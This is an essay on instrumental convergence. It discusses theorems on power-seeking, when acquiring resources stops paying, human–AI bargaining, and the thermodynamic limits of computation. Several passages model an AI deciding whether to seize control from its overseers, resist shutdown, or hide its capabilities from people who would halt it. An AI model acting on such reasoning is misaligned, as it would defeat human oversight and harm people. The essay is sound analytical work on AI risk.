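The difficulty shrinks as absolute power comes within reach. An agent has absolute power if it can bring about any outcome with certainty, and no position is better, whatever the agent wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, because expected utility changes smoothly with probabilities. An agent with a real chance of getting it might take large risks, unless its prospects are already good or the attempt would require giving up much of what it values. Tarsney's results support much weaker predictions about rivals of similar strength, when none can come close to absolute power and the struggle rules out things like a quiet private life. This fits Bostrom's view that the case for unlimited acquisition is strongest for a superintelligence without serious rivals.

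One agent can have power in this sense without depriving others of it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the choice of topping. One person's gain in power is another's loss only when they want different things and won't give way.

### Gallow's agent with random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), used similar tools and reached more sceptical conclusions. Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown, and assigns each way the world might turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy Sia. The numbers are independent, have the same expected value, and are as likely to fall above it as below it by any given amount. Gallow then proves that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, such as seizing a power station and leaving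 it alone, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one to the other.

This seems to conflict with Tarsney's result about the doors, mainly because Gallow and Tarsney divide up the outcomes differently. Gallow's worlds include the choice itself, so getting tea through one door and getting tea through the other are different worlds, with unrelated values. Gallow defends this by arguing that real agents can care how they get an outcome. For example, an agent calculating digits of pi might prefer not to stop to repurpose humanity's atoms. If the values are also identically distributed, the door with the later choice gives Sia the better of two random values, while the other door gives it only one. Sia then takes the door with the choice two times in three instead of three times in four. Having a later choice is still an advantage, but we can no longer presume that Sia will favour an act because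 it gathers resources.

Gallow also finds that when there are three or more acts, Sia is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result is worth exactly as much as that result, which may be very high or very low. The value of an act that might lead to a hundred different worlds is an average of a hundred random values, which is usually middling. The best act is therefore more often one with a predictable result, and so is the worst. Gallow proves this for normally distributed desires, where the spread in an act's expected utility is proportional to √ΣP(*W*)², with P(*W*) the probability that the act leads to world *W*. This quantity is 1 for a certain result and 0.1 for a hundred equally likely ones. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, the chances of Sia choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%. Gathering resources doesn't obviously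 leave less to chance, and Sia might leave more to chance by improving its own mind, since it couldn't foresee what it would then choose.

Gallow proves that in such a decision, with *n* acts available, Sia has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given act. This minimum is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four, so the chance of choosing a particular act can be negligible only when many acts are available.

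Sia also tends to favour acts that allow more choices later. Suppose it can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes with independent and identically distributed values, today's is the best one time in five, so Sia waits four times in five. But favouring later choices can lead Sia to risk its survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Only one plan takes the safe option at once, and all the others begin with a round of roulette. If Sia settles on a plan in advance and everything else is equal, it will probably play.

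In many decisions, Sia would also tend to keep its present desires, since changing them may take away an option it would have chosen. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the general version of this claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow stresses that an act can be more likely than some alternatives and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. It also isn't clear that preferring to have more choices later would make an agent more likely to eliminate humanity, because other agents tend to create decisions for it to make, and a world without people might offer fewer of them.

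Gallow also suspects that claims about power can be true by definition. If "power" means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is of course useful, but so are birthday candles that one can have without giving anything up. Tarsney grants that the results for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but replies that they still show that an agent may accept sacrifices and risks to gain power, and that they cover goals such as survival and information, which other writers had proposed separately.

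Gallow gets even odds by assigning outcomes unrelated random values. Under this method, the chess robot would be as likely to prefer winning 100 games with its old processor as winning 140 with a faster one. Hardly any goal drawn this way has the form "the more of this, the better", yet people often give machines such goals, including winning games, proving theorems or making a profit. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow identified the probability distribution over desires as the assumption to challenge, and asked critics which one they would use instead. A defender of the pursuit claim could answer that the distribution should favour goals like the chess robot's. That seems to me a reasonable description of many machines' tasks, but it gives up the attempt to predict behaviour without any knowledge of the goal.

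### Whether the count applies to a real agent

Thorstad accepts the proofs by Turner and colleagues but disputes their relevance. A tendency to avoid shutdown would make a machine harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but Thorstad points out that this doesn't show why it would try in the first place. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve whatever it wants, which might be something like saving the whales. The conjecture about accumulating resources would help explain why a machine would try to disempower humanity, but Turner and colleagues did not prove it.

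Another objection concerns how the theorems count states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where an agent can move around freely and do harmless things, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything in the two rooms, the theorems imply that the agent will tend to go there. For instance, if a patient agent can settle in any of 95 states in Dreamland or 5 outside it, and no two states have equal rewards, it enters Dreamland under 95% of the permutations of those rewards.

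Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems have a problem whichever way they respond. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to remove the danger. If they say that a sophisticated agent would value the states in Dreamland alike because it would see how similar they are, then the number of states is little evidence of what the agent will choose. The original argument then loses its basis, which was that shutdown is only one state.

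The more promising response is to accept that raw numbers of states prove little and to count only differences that an agent's goal might plausibly depend on. A chess robot has no reason to care how many sheep it has counted, but the states outside Dreamland differ in how many games it wins. This keeps the prediction that the robot would stay out, but requires an assumption about its goal. Tarsney's results for inclusion and interiority avoid the problem differently, by comparing lotteries over the same outcomes without relabelling anything. But they don't predict what the robot would do about Dreamland, because neither choice there offers the lotteries of the other.

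Thorstad's deepest objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. An agent that values shutdown at 3, each state of the left-hand room at 2 and each state of the right-hand room at 1 will shut itself down. Most other arrangements of these numbers would lead it to keep running, but that matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options raises the share of permutations that favour a crime from half to three-quarters, but it makes Thorstad hardly any more likely to commit one. Upbringing doesn't assign values at random, and Thorstad expects that reasonably good training wouldn't either.

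Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this, noting that some permutations may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they suspect that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar go further by excluding goals that conflict with training. The disagreement then depends on how far training settles an agent's values in new situations. Thorstad's comparison works because human values carry over: a kind person doesn't need separate lessons against blackmail and murder. If a machine's values carry over as well as that, giving it more harmful options changes little. If training shapes its conduct only in familiar situations, its values are hardest to predict when it first has a real opportunity to gain power, and counting the goals that training has not ruled out becomes more informative. The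 theorems are compatible with both possibilities, so choosing between them requires evidence about how trained systems behave.

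## When acquiring more stops paying

An agent that finds resources useful can still have good reason to stop gathering them. To get each new processor or power station, it must give up something, such as time or the goodwill of its neighbours, and eventually the next one may be worth less than what it gives up. The theorems about random goals don't show where this point lies, because they mostly count the goals that favour one position over another, whatever the size of the difference.

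### A rule for stopping

Suppose an agent holds *R* units of resources, expects to get utility U(*R*) from using them, and gives up utility *c* for each unit. It does best by maximizing U(*R*) − *cR*, so it should keep acquiring resources until the gain in U(*R*) from one more unit falls to *c*. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" applies similar reasoning inside a machine, which should move resources between its parts until an extra unit would add the same expected utility in every part.

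A machine that wants to win as many games as possible might have U(*R*) = *R*, so that every unit adds 1 however many it already holds. If *c* is below 1, it takes everything it can reach, and if *c* is above 1, it takes nothing. Other goals are satiable: each unit adds less than the one before, and utility approaches a ceiling. If U(*R*) = 1 − e^(−*R*), the ceiling is 1 and a little more of the resource adds utility at the rate e^(−*R*). Setting this equal to *c* gives the stopping point:

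*R* = ln(1/*c*)

The table compares these two goals with another satiable one, U(*R*) = *R*/(1 + *R*), which approaches the same ceiling more slowly.

| Cost per unit, *c* | Units taken if U = *R* | Units taken if U = 1 − e^(−*R*) | Units taken if U = *R*/(1 + *R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Everything | 4.6 | 9 |
| 0.0001 | Everything | 9.2 | 99 |
| 0.000000000001 | Everything | 27.6 | 999,999 |

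When the cost falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the agent with the exponential goal only doubles its demand, while the slower one increases its demand elevenfold. So a ceiling doesn't guarantee modest demands, which depend heavily on how quickly the agent approaches it. If resources cost nothing, all three agents take everything, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, where idle resources carry no penalty. But even the agent with the unlimited goal stops early if costs rise as the easiest sources run out, because it won't take a unit that costs more than 1.

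In this calculation, an agent counts only the drawbacks that matter to it. A machine would count polluting a river as a drawback only if it cared about the river, needed the water, or expected the people downstream to respond.

### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's argument requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what "promote" means here. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this definition doesn't specify the baseline for comparison.

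The baseline for judging whether an action promotes a goal can't be the chance of success if the agent did nothing. If a job applicant will get the post only by doing nothing, then doing nothing clearly promotes the goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Comparing the action with not performing it fails too. Suppose an email to either the head of department or the dean would secure the job, and the applicant will write to the dean if not to the head. Writing to the head guarantees the job, but the applicant would be just as likely to get it without doing so. Sharadin also rejects a comparison with the probability just before the action. An academic who will almost certainly publish regularly may have a 91% chance of a permanent post. Publishing only occasionally would lower this to 75%, but it would still promote the goal to some extent, because the chance would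 be 0.1% if the academic published nothing.

Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote nearly every goal, but this is alarming only if agents often face that choice. Sharadin argues that acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources would not promote nearly every goal, though it would be alarming if it did. If you want to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a dollar serves you as well as a million. If you want to be middle class, a million may be too much. Sharadin adds that we could give every agent, artificial or human, a basic income, so that none would have to choose between extreme resources and nothing.

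The stopping rule also compares having one more unit with having only what the agent already has. But the chance of success is rarely exactly the same in both cases. If the shop is shut, a millionaire could pay the owner to open it. The gum buyer doesn't seek a million dollars because getting them would take years and add almost nothing to the chance of buying gum. Sharadin suspects that reasons to acquire extreme resources would usually be very weak even where they exist. This claim is more persuasive, and it holds for goals like buying gum. But the chess robot could always win more games with more hardware, so a basic income would do little to satisfy it.

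### Making sure of a modest goal

The main reply to the hope that modest goals will limit how much machines acquire is that extra resources can still slightly raise the probability of success. Suppose a machine's only goal is that one particular paperclip should exist. After making it, the machine could still use resources to check that it had succeeded and to guard the paperclip against loss. Bostrom likewise expected a machine that counts grains of sand to have some use for backup systems and defences.

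Suppose there is a 10% chance that the machine has failed without noticing, and that each check, along with any needed repair, halves that chance. The first check adds 5 percentage points to the probability of success, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth about 0.6. If the machine would give up at most one percentage point to avoid a check, it stops after three. If it would give up only a ten-thousandth of that, it stops after sixteen. Sixteen checks are more than a person would bother with, but they give the machine little reason to take over the world.

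However, a machine with only one goal may have no other use for its time and energy, so the only drawback to more checks may be danger to the paperclip. Suppose the paperclip has a 0.1% chance of being lost if the machine leaves people alone and a 0.01% chance if the machine rules them, and that people would destroy the paperclip after a failed takeover. The machine then does better by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99.91%. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible might be able to make a hundred times as many by taking over. If failure would leave it with none, it should try at any chance of success above 1%.

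A modest goal therefore makes an agent far more cautious, but only while it has something to lose by trying to take over. If a machine could take over without risk, the reply would succeed, because even a tiny improvement in the paperclip's prospects would be reason enough to do it.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, made a similar argument about a reinforcement learner, whose goal, in Dewey's account, is to maximise its expected rewards. If it were clever enough, it might take control of the mechanism that issues them and give itself the highest reward at every step. Dewey argued that it would still gather resources to keep the rewards coming, since a power cut or a worried engineer could end them. The total reward grows with the number of steps, so the agent gains by making the rewards last longer, even when each one is already at its maximum. The argument applies only to systems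 that value reward itself, and Turner now doubts that training produces such systems.

### Deadlines and impatience

A deadline limits what an agent can gain from gathering resources, because gathering them takes time. Suppose a machine produces one unit a day and must stop work for a day to get a second server, which doubles its output. With *T* days left, it produces *T* units if it keeps working and 2(*T* − 1) if it gets the server, so getting the server increases its total output only if more than two days remain. Resources are of no use to it after the deadline.

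Discounting has a more gradual effect. A solar panel that yields one unit of utility at every step, starting with the next, is worth γ/(1 − γ) to an agent with discount rate γ. This is 99 units at a discount rate of 0.99, 9 units at 0.9 and 1 unit at 0.5, so a patient agent will give up much more to acquire equipment. Discounting also limits what Dewey's agent can gain by lasting longer. At a discount rate of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1 per step, its rewards from a hundred steps onwards are worth less than 0.0003 in total.

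Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, applied discounting to an agent that could seize control from the people overseeing it. The agent earns 1 at each step, and the overseers shut it down with probability *p* per step. If it cooperates, its expected total is 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)). If it seizes control, it pays a cost *C* and earns nothing during the first step, but then it earns 1 at every later step with no risk of shutdown. Seizure pays if *C* is below this threshold:

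*C*\* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))

A patient agent with γ = 0.99, facing a 1% risk of shutdown per step, would accept a loss of up to 99 − 50.25 = 48.75 to seize control. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, the threshold falls to 3.74, even though shutdown is ten times as likely. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk, the threshold is below zero, so the agent would not seize control even if the loss were zero.

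Saklakov assumes that seizure always succeeds. If a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown but carries no other penalty, the patient agent needs at least a 51% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. The threshold also depends heavily on what the overseers do. If they shut the patient agent down with a probability of only 0.01% per step, cooperating is worth 99.02, while a takeover is worth only 99, even if it is certain to succeed and carries no penalty. Overseers can therefore weaken the agent's motive by using the off switch less, but this conflicts with the switch's purpose if they installed it because they don't trust the agent. The model also assumes that the agent earns the same amount per step after seizure as before. This leaves out an important motive, because an agent with an unlimited goal would also value what it could do with the resources it took.

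### Other goals and other ways of choosing

Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank fits the stopping rule if we count damage to an agent's other goals as a loss. Other goals restrain an agent only if acquiring more would damage them. A robot that wants both to win chess games and to cure patients has two uses for every processor, so its second goal can give it another reason to acquire processors.

An agent's concern for others restrains it more reliably if its other goals are satiable. Suppose a robbery brings in *R*, and the agent's concern for the victims lowers its utility by 1,000. If its utility from the proceeds is U = *R*, it robs whenever it expects to gain more than 1,000, so large enough proceeds override its concern. If U = 1 − e^(−*R*), the proceeds can never add more than 1, so even a weak concern that lowers its utility by just over 1 prevents the robbery, however large *R* is. Thorstad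 calls the dangerous case "rapid swamping", in which an agent can get so much of what it values that this outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity.

Thorstad accepts that many machines will have slightly wrong goals, such as caring a little too much about whether people drink green tea, but sees no good reason to expect errors large enough to cause swamping. Judging by the robbery calculation, the errors may not need to be large. An agent with an unlimited goal, a finite concern for people and a big enough opportunity is at risk of swamping, and its concern for people could look adequate whenever less was at stake.

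Designers could also change how the agent chooses. Simon's threshold rule, satisficing, doesn't by itself exclude extreme plans, but designers could require the agent to choose the plan that passes the threshold with the fewest resources. With U = 1 − e^(−*R*) and a threshold of 0.9, the agent would take 2.3 units, however little utility it lost by acquiring more. A maximiser would take 9.2 units if acquiring each one reduced its utility by 0.0001. This added requirement depends on the agent's measure of resources, which would have to include what any helpers it builds go on to use. The threshold must also be easy to reach, because an agent that can pass it only by using everything available will do so.

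Some philosophers doubt that capable agents will maximise expected utility. Thorstad notes that Adam Bales has questioned whether artificial agents would do so. Omohundro argued that they would, because inconsistent agents waste resources, like the person driving in circles between cities. Elliott Thornley has argued that an agent can avoid such losses while having preference gaps, where it neither prefers one of two options nor regards them as equally good. If an agent has such a gap between more computing capacity and less, there may be no price *c* that it would pay for more. More capacity could still help the agent, so these doubts don't affect the usefulness claim, but they make the prediction about how much it would take much less certain.

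An agent is also limited to the options it considers. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, argues against Omohundro that a chess program searches among chess moves and that its goal has no meaning outside the game. More computing power would make it a better player but would never lead it to rob a bank. This is right about ordinary chess programs. The post concedes that a program whose options include actions in the wider world could find the tactics Omohundro feared. Omohundro's robot is such a program, since it can buy books and hire tutors.

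### Trading for resources or taking them

Much of what a machine could use already belongs to someone. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways of getting it, and the agent's choice among them again depends on gains and losses. Suppose people hold resources worth 100 to a machine, that it would lose 25 by fighting for them whether or not it won, and that trade would bring it 40. If its chance of winning is *p*, seizure is worth 100*p* − 25. At a 60% chance this comes to 35, so trade is better. Seizure becomes better once the chance exceeds 65%.

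Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, used this kind of comparison to argue that the drives are less threatening when an AI could plausibly but not confidently defeat humanity. An AI that is less likely to win is also less inclined to attack. Shulman also thought AIs would be safer if few resources were enough to satisfy them. If the 40 units from trade gave the machine 95% of its maximum possible utility, and defeat would leave it with nothing, it would have to be more than 95% sure of winning before it attacked.

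Some writers expect trade to prevail for more general reasons. The AI researcher Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent systems would have to become ethical. In 2007, J. Storrs Hall based a similar hope on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

For example, suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or repair 50 pumps, while a person can write one report or repair two pumps. The machine gives up two reports for each pump it repairs, and the person gives up half a report. If the machine gives the person one report for each pump the person repairs, both gain.

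But the person also needs food, energy and somewhere to live. An hour of the person's repairs saves the machine 2.4 minutes. If the land and energy that support the person could run a second machine for more than 2.4 minutes of every hour, the first machine would produce more by taking them. According to Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), Noah Smith, an economics writer who is optimistic about human jobs, makes an exception for this kind of case. Mohseni also points to US horses and mules, whose numbers fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Hall and Waser that an agent will trade only while it gains more by trading than by force.

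Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing the balance by giving AIs basic private-law rights, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property. They fear that humans and AIs would otherwise each do best by attacking, whatever the other did, even though both would end up worse off. The rights would let the two sides make a long series of small, profitable deals. If trade brought an AI 8 a year, starting now, and each year's income counted nine-tenths as much as the previous year's, the series would be worth 80, more than the 65 it could expect from seizure at a 90% chance of winning. Patience makes an agent more peaceful here, whereas in Saklakov's model it makes seizure more attractive because the agent expects people to cut off its income. Salib and Goldstein don't consider these rights a complete solution, and they set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people.

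Weaker parties may also survive by making attacks on them use up a lot of resources. In the abstract of a talk, Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems (2009), described rivals that make their own structures so complicated that competitors waste resources trying to understand them. Posing a hard problem is probably easier than solving one, so a weak party might keep a stronger one busy, and both would have reason to agree on peace instead. This would work better for some resources than for others. A good cipher can protect a secret from a far more powerful computer, but it can't stop a machine from covering a wheat field with solar panels.

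### Whether abundance elsewhere protects people

The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 2015 that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that the existence of more energy elsewhere isn't enough to show that a machine would spare the Earth. Stripping the Earth would also have to use more resources than it yielded, which they find implausible. By their figures, each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and living matter holds on average another 100 million joules per square metre. A machine could burn that matter only once, for the equivalent of about ten days of sunlight, so most of the long-term value lies in the land and the light that falls on it.

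Which side is right depends on the machine's goal. If U = *R*, a unit of energy from the Earth is worth as much to a machine with a billion units from the asteroids as to a machine with none. Tipler's argument then fails, unless the Earth is unusually hard to exploit. If U = 1 − e^(−*R*), another unit would add only about one billionth to U for a machine that has already collected 20 units elsewhere, so a slight difficulty or a slight concern for people would be enough to keep it away. Even then, Tipler's argument works only if the machine gets its supplies elsewhere first. People would build such a machine on Earth, so its first few units, which are worth the most to it, would probably come from here.

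### Bargaining with machines that need people less

At a 90% chance of winning, the machine in the earlier example preferred seizure to a trade worth 40, but people could make it a better offer. If people would also lose 25 by fighting, they could expect only 10 − 25 = −15 from a war, while the machine could expect 65. Both would do better if people handed over 70 and kept 30. The political scientist James Fearon made the general point about states in 1995. As *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* explains, fighting is wasteful, so both sides gain by agreeing on a division that reflects their strength. The machine in this example acquires most of the resources without fighting, so showing that war is irrational doesn't refute the pursuit claim.

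Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. They may misjudge each other's strength and resolve, because each has an incentive to misrepresent its own, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both problems are especially likely between humans and AIs with broadly human abilities. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to interpret how it works, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently.

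Mohseni's model shows how the first problem could arise even with a well-meaning AI. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then a capable AI that wants to keep running does best to hide its ability, provided that hiding it is easy enough. This holds whether or not the AI shares human values, so concealment under these conditions is not evidence of bad intentions.

The second problem grows as the machine gets stronger. A machine that expects to become much stronger cannot easily convince people that it will keep today's terms, so they may prefer to halt its development even when both sides would gain from continuing. Mohseni therefore recommends finding ways to bind AIs to future terms while people can still stop development. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions tools that might make AIs' commitments easier to trust, such as interpretability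 methods that let others verify them. It lists the division of computing capacity among the things AIs might bargain over.

Mohseni's main question is whether a successful bargain would leave people as well off as they were before AI. Suppose that reaching this level takes a share *x* of all resources. AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so *x* can be small: in the paper's working formula, a tenfold rise in productivity reduces it to a tenth. Let *d* be the fraction of the AI's output that depends on human cooperation, and *h* the fraction that people could destroy if talks failed. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, it will accept a bargain that leaves them better off than before only if:

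*d* + *h* > *x*

With *x* at 0.1, people have enough leverage if the AI depends on them for 30% of its output, but not if it depends on them for 2% and they could destroy another 1%. Even when they have enough leverage, an AI that bargains hard enough may push them below their old standard of living, because they will accept anything better than what they would get if talks failed.

If people lose this leverage, they depend on the AI caring about them. Suppose it gives their welfare a weight *a* and its own goal a weight 1 − *a*, and could produce *k* units of its own goal from all the resources. For an AI that no longer needs people and has nothing to fear from them, Mohseni proves that a bargain can leave them better off than before only if *a* is at least:

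*kx*/(*kx* + 0.63)

The 0.63 is human welfare before AI in the same formula. If *x* stays at 0.1, the minimum weight is 61% when *k* is 10 and 99% when *k* is 1,000. These percentages depend on the units we use to measure the two kinds of welfare, but in any units the minimum approaches 100% as *k* grows, because the AI gives up more and more of what it wants by leaving people their share.

The result changes if people's needs shrink as fast as the AI's abilities grow. If *k* is 1,000 and *x* has fallen to 0.001, the minimum weight is again 61%. Mohseni doubts that needs would keep shrinking that fast, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. An AI with a satiable goal would also need less concern for people, because extra resources would eventually be worth little to it. Mohseni's claim that alignment must become nearly perfect therefore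 depends on the premise that AIs will have insatiable goals. Mohseni supports that premise partly with the work of Omohundro, Bostrom and Turner on instrumental convergence, so the result is not independent evidence that AIs would have such goals.

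## The energy and matter that thinking and acting require

Any real agent, whatever its goal, has to use free energy to work out what to do and then to do it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares left such physical needs out of their model, but the physical argument for resource acquisition starts from them. Its strength depends on how much energy an agent must use, and on what the agent gains by having more than that.

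### The cost of erasing a bit

To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever it was before. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that this has a minimum cost. The basic laws of motion never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state. If a memory that could have been in either of two states ends up in a single standard one, the difference must survive somewhere else, usually as extra disorder in the motion of nearby molecules. In surroundings at temperature *T*, this releases heat of at least:

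*Q* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K (about 27°C), the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, could power at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures a second. This minimum is lower in colder surroundings, which in principle gives an agent a reason to delay its computing until the universe cools. Refrigerating the computer doesn't help, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

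Copying a bit onto a blank memory doesn't require this energy, and neither does erasing one of two copies known to be identical, because a machine can undo either step. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett (2011) contrasts this with an older belief, shared by von Neumann, that every elementary step of a computation must use about *kT* of energy.

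Physicists widely accept Landauer's principle, though *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews many objections. John Earman and John Norton pointed out that the principle depends on the second law of thermodynamics, by which total disorder doesn't decrease, and so adds nothing to that law. Bennett partly agrees. This doesn't weaken the argument about agents, because the second law is about as secure as anything in physics.

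Other critics have described mechanisms that seem to erase a bit without using energy, such as a gear that pushes a key back to the middle from either the left or the right. Bennett replies that when the two paths merge, the key suddenly has twice as much room to move around in, like a gas leaking into an empty chamber. The gear then has to do work to squeeze the key back into its original range.

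*Hamiltonian Memory* (2020) mentions a version of the principle in which the computer uses angular momentum instead of energy. But the computer always has to move disorder into its surroundings, usually by turning free energy into heat.

### Why an agent has to keep paying

An agent could avoid erasing anything by keeping every bit it records, but its memory is finite. A camera that records a billion unpredictable bits a second fills a terabyte in a little over two hours. After that, the agent has to erase old data or find more matter to use as memory.

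An agent's equipment also decays. Stray heat flips bits and metal corrodes, and repairs use free energy. If errors appear at a rate of ε bits per second, removing them takes at least ε*kT* ln 2 joules per second. Omohundro expected agents to protect their data by storing it redundantly and in several places, which also takes more hardware.

Acting on the world usually takes much more energy than the minimum for thinking. Lifting a kilogram by one metre takes 9.8 joules, enough to erase 3.4 × 10²¹ bits at Landauer's minimum. Sending it out of the Earth's gravity takes about 63 million joules. An agent can recover some of this energy, as an electric car does when it brakes, but it always loses some to friction.

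Almost every goal that an agent pursues in the world therefore requires some free energy. An agent that only wants a boulder to stay where it is may not have to do anything, though it would need energy to keep checking. The minimum can also be tiny, such as about three trillionths of a watt to erase the camera's data as fast as it arrives.

### How much present computers use

Today's computers use far more energy than the minimum. According to the chip company NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre built from its Vera Rubin machines can perform up to 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second on four-bit numbers. At that rate, each operation uses 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, which is 25 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

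Part of this gap comes from the way engineers build chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient conventional chips could become. A transistor needs ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy to hold a bit reliably, and a four-bit operation involves switching between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The chip must also charge the wires between them, which probably takes more energy than the transistors do. Moving data over longer distances takes even more energy. Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about thirty times as much as a whole operation on 16-bit numbers.

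Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. That is about 200 times the efficiency of a leading 2023 chip and 340 times that of the whole Vera Rubin site, including overheads such as cooling. Less than half the power in AI data centres reaches the chips, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI.

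Ostrovsky puts the training of a leading language model at around 10²⁶ calculations. If these were all four-bit operations, they would take very different amounts of energy at each level of efficiency:

| Efficiency | Energy for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| Vera Rubin site at peak speed | 2 gigawatt-hours |
| Ho and colleagues' limit for conventional chips | 6 megawatt-hours |
| Landauer's minimum, erasing 30 bits per operation | 2.4 kilowatt-hours |

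AI uses as much electricity as it does because of present engineering; thermodynamics would allow the same calculations with a minute fraction of it. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, and expected this to roughly double by 2030. Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

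### Limits on speed and storage

Landauer's principle concerns energy that a computer uses up. Its speed and memory are also limited by the energy it contains, most of which is locked up in its matter. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E* needs a time of at least πħ/2*E* to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. It can therefore perform at most this many elementary operations per second:

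2*E*/πħ

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that an imaginary one-kilogram laptop could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second if all its mass were available as energy. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise this limit, because each gets only a share of the energy and runs correspondingly slower.

Memory depends on how many distinguishable states a system can be in. Lloyd estimated that a kilogram in a volume of one litre could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Jacob Bekenstein had found a more general limit for a system of radius *R* and energy *E*:

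bits ≤ 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2)

Here *c* is the speed of light. For a one-litre, one-kilogram sphere, the formula gives a maximum of 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, so Lloyd's laptop is well below the limit.

Nobody is likely to build this laptop, because its memory would be a plasma at more than 500 million degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, the laptop would have to take in and give off about as much power as the Sun produces to get rid of the errors. Lloyd also considered ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus, which might reach 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram. That would still be an enormous improvement on today's computers.

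At any given level of technology, twice the matter and energy allow about twice as much computation, but not always a faster answer. Light travels only 16 centimetres in one tick of a 1.83-gigahertz chip, so distant parts of a large computer have to wait for signals from each other. If every step of a task depends on the one before, a second computer adds little, and one on another planet adds even less. An agent that can split its task into independent parts has more reason to spread out.

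### What reversible computing could save

A computer can avoid most erasures by never discarding anything it cannot reconstruct. Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can work this way if it keeps a copy of its input. The computer records its intermediate steps, copies the answer, and runs backwards to clear the records. On suitable hardware, the energy it loses per step approaches zero as it runs more slowly. Cells do something similar when they copy DNA into RNA, which is close to reversible. Engineers have built electronic circuits on this principle that waste much less energy than ordinary ones, but Ho and colleagues leave reversible computing out of their estimate because it would require substantially redesigning chips.

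Running slowly means using more machines to do the same work in the same time. Suppose the energy lost per step is *av*, where *v* is a machine's speed and *a* is a constant. *N* machines then perform *F* = *Nv* steps a second and use this much power:

*P* = *Nv* × *av* = *aF*²/*N*

In reversible computing, ten times as many machines, each running at a tenth of the speed, do the same work on a tenth of the power. This saves energy by using more matter, so an agent that adopted it might want more hardware than before. The agent would still need energy to correct errors and to erase new observations, which it couldn't reconstruct afterwards.

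### What more computation is worth

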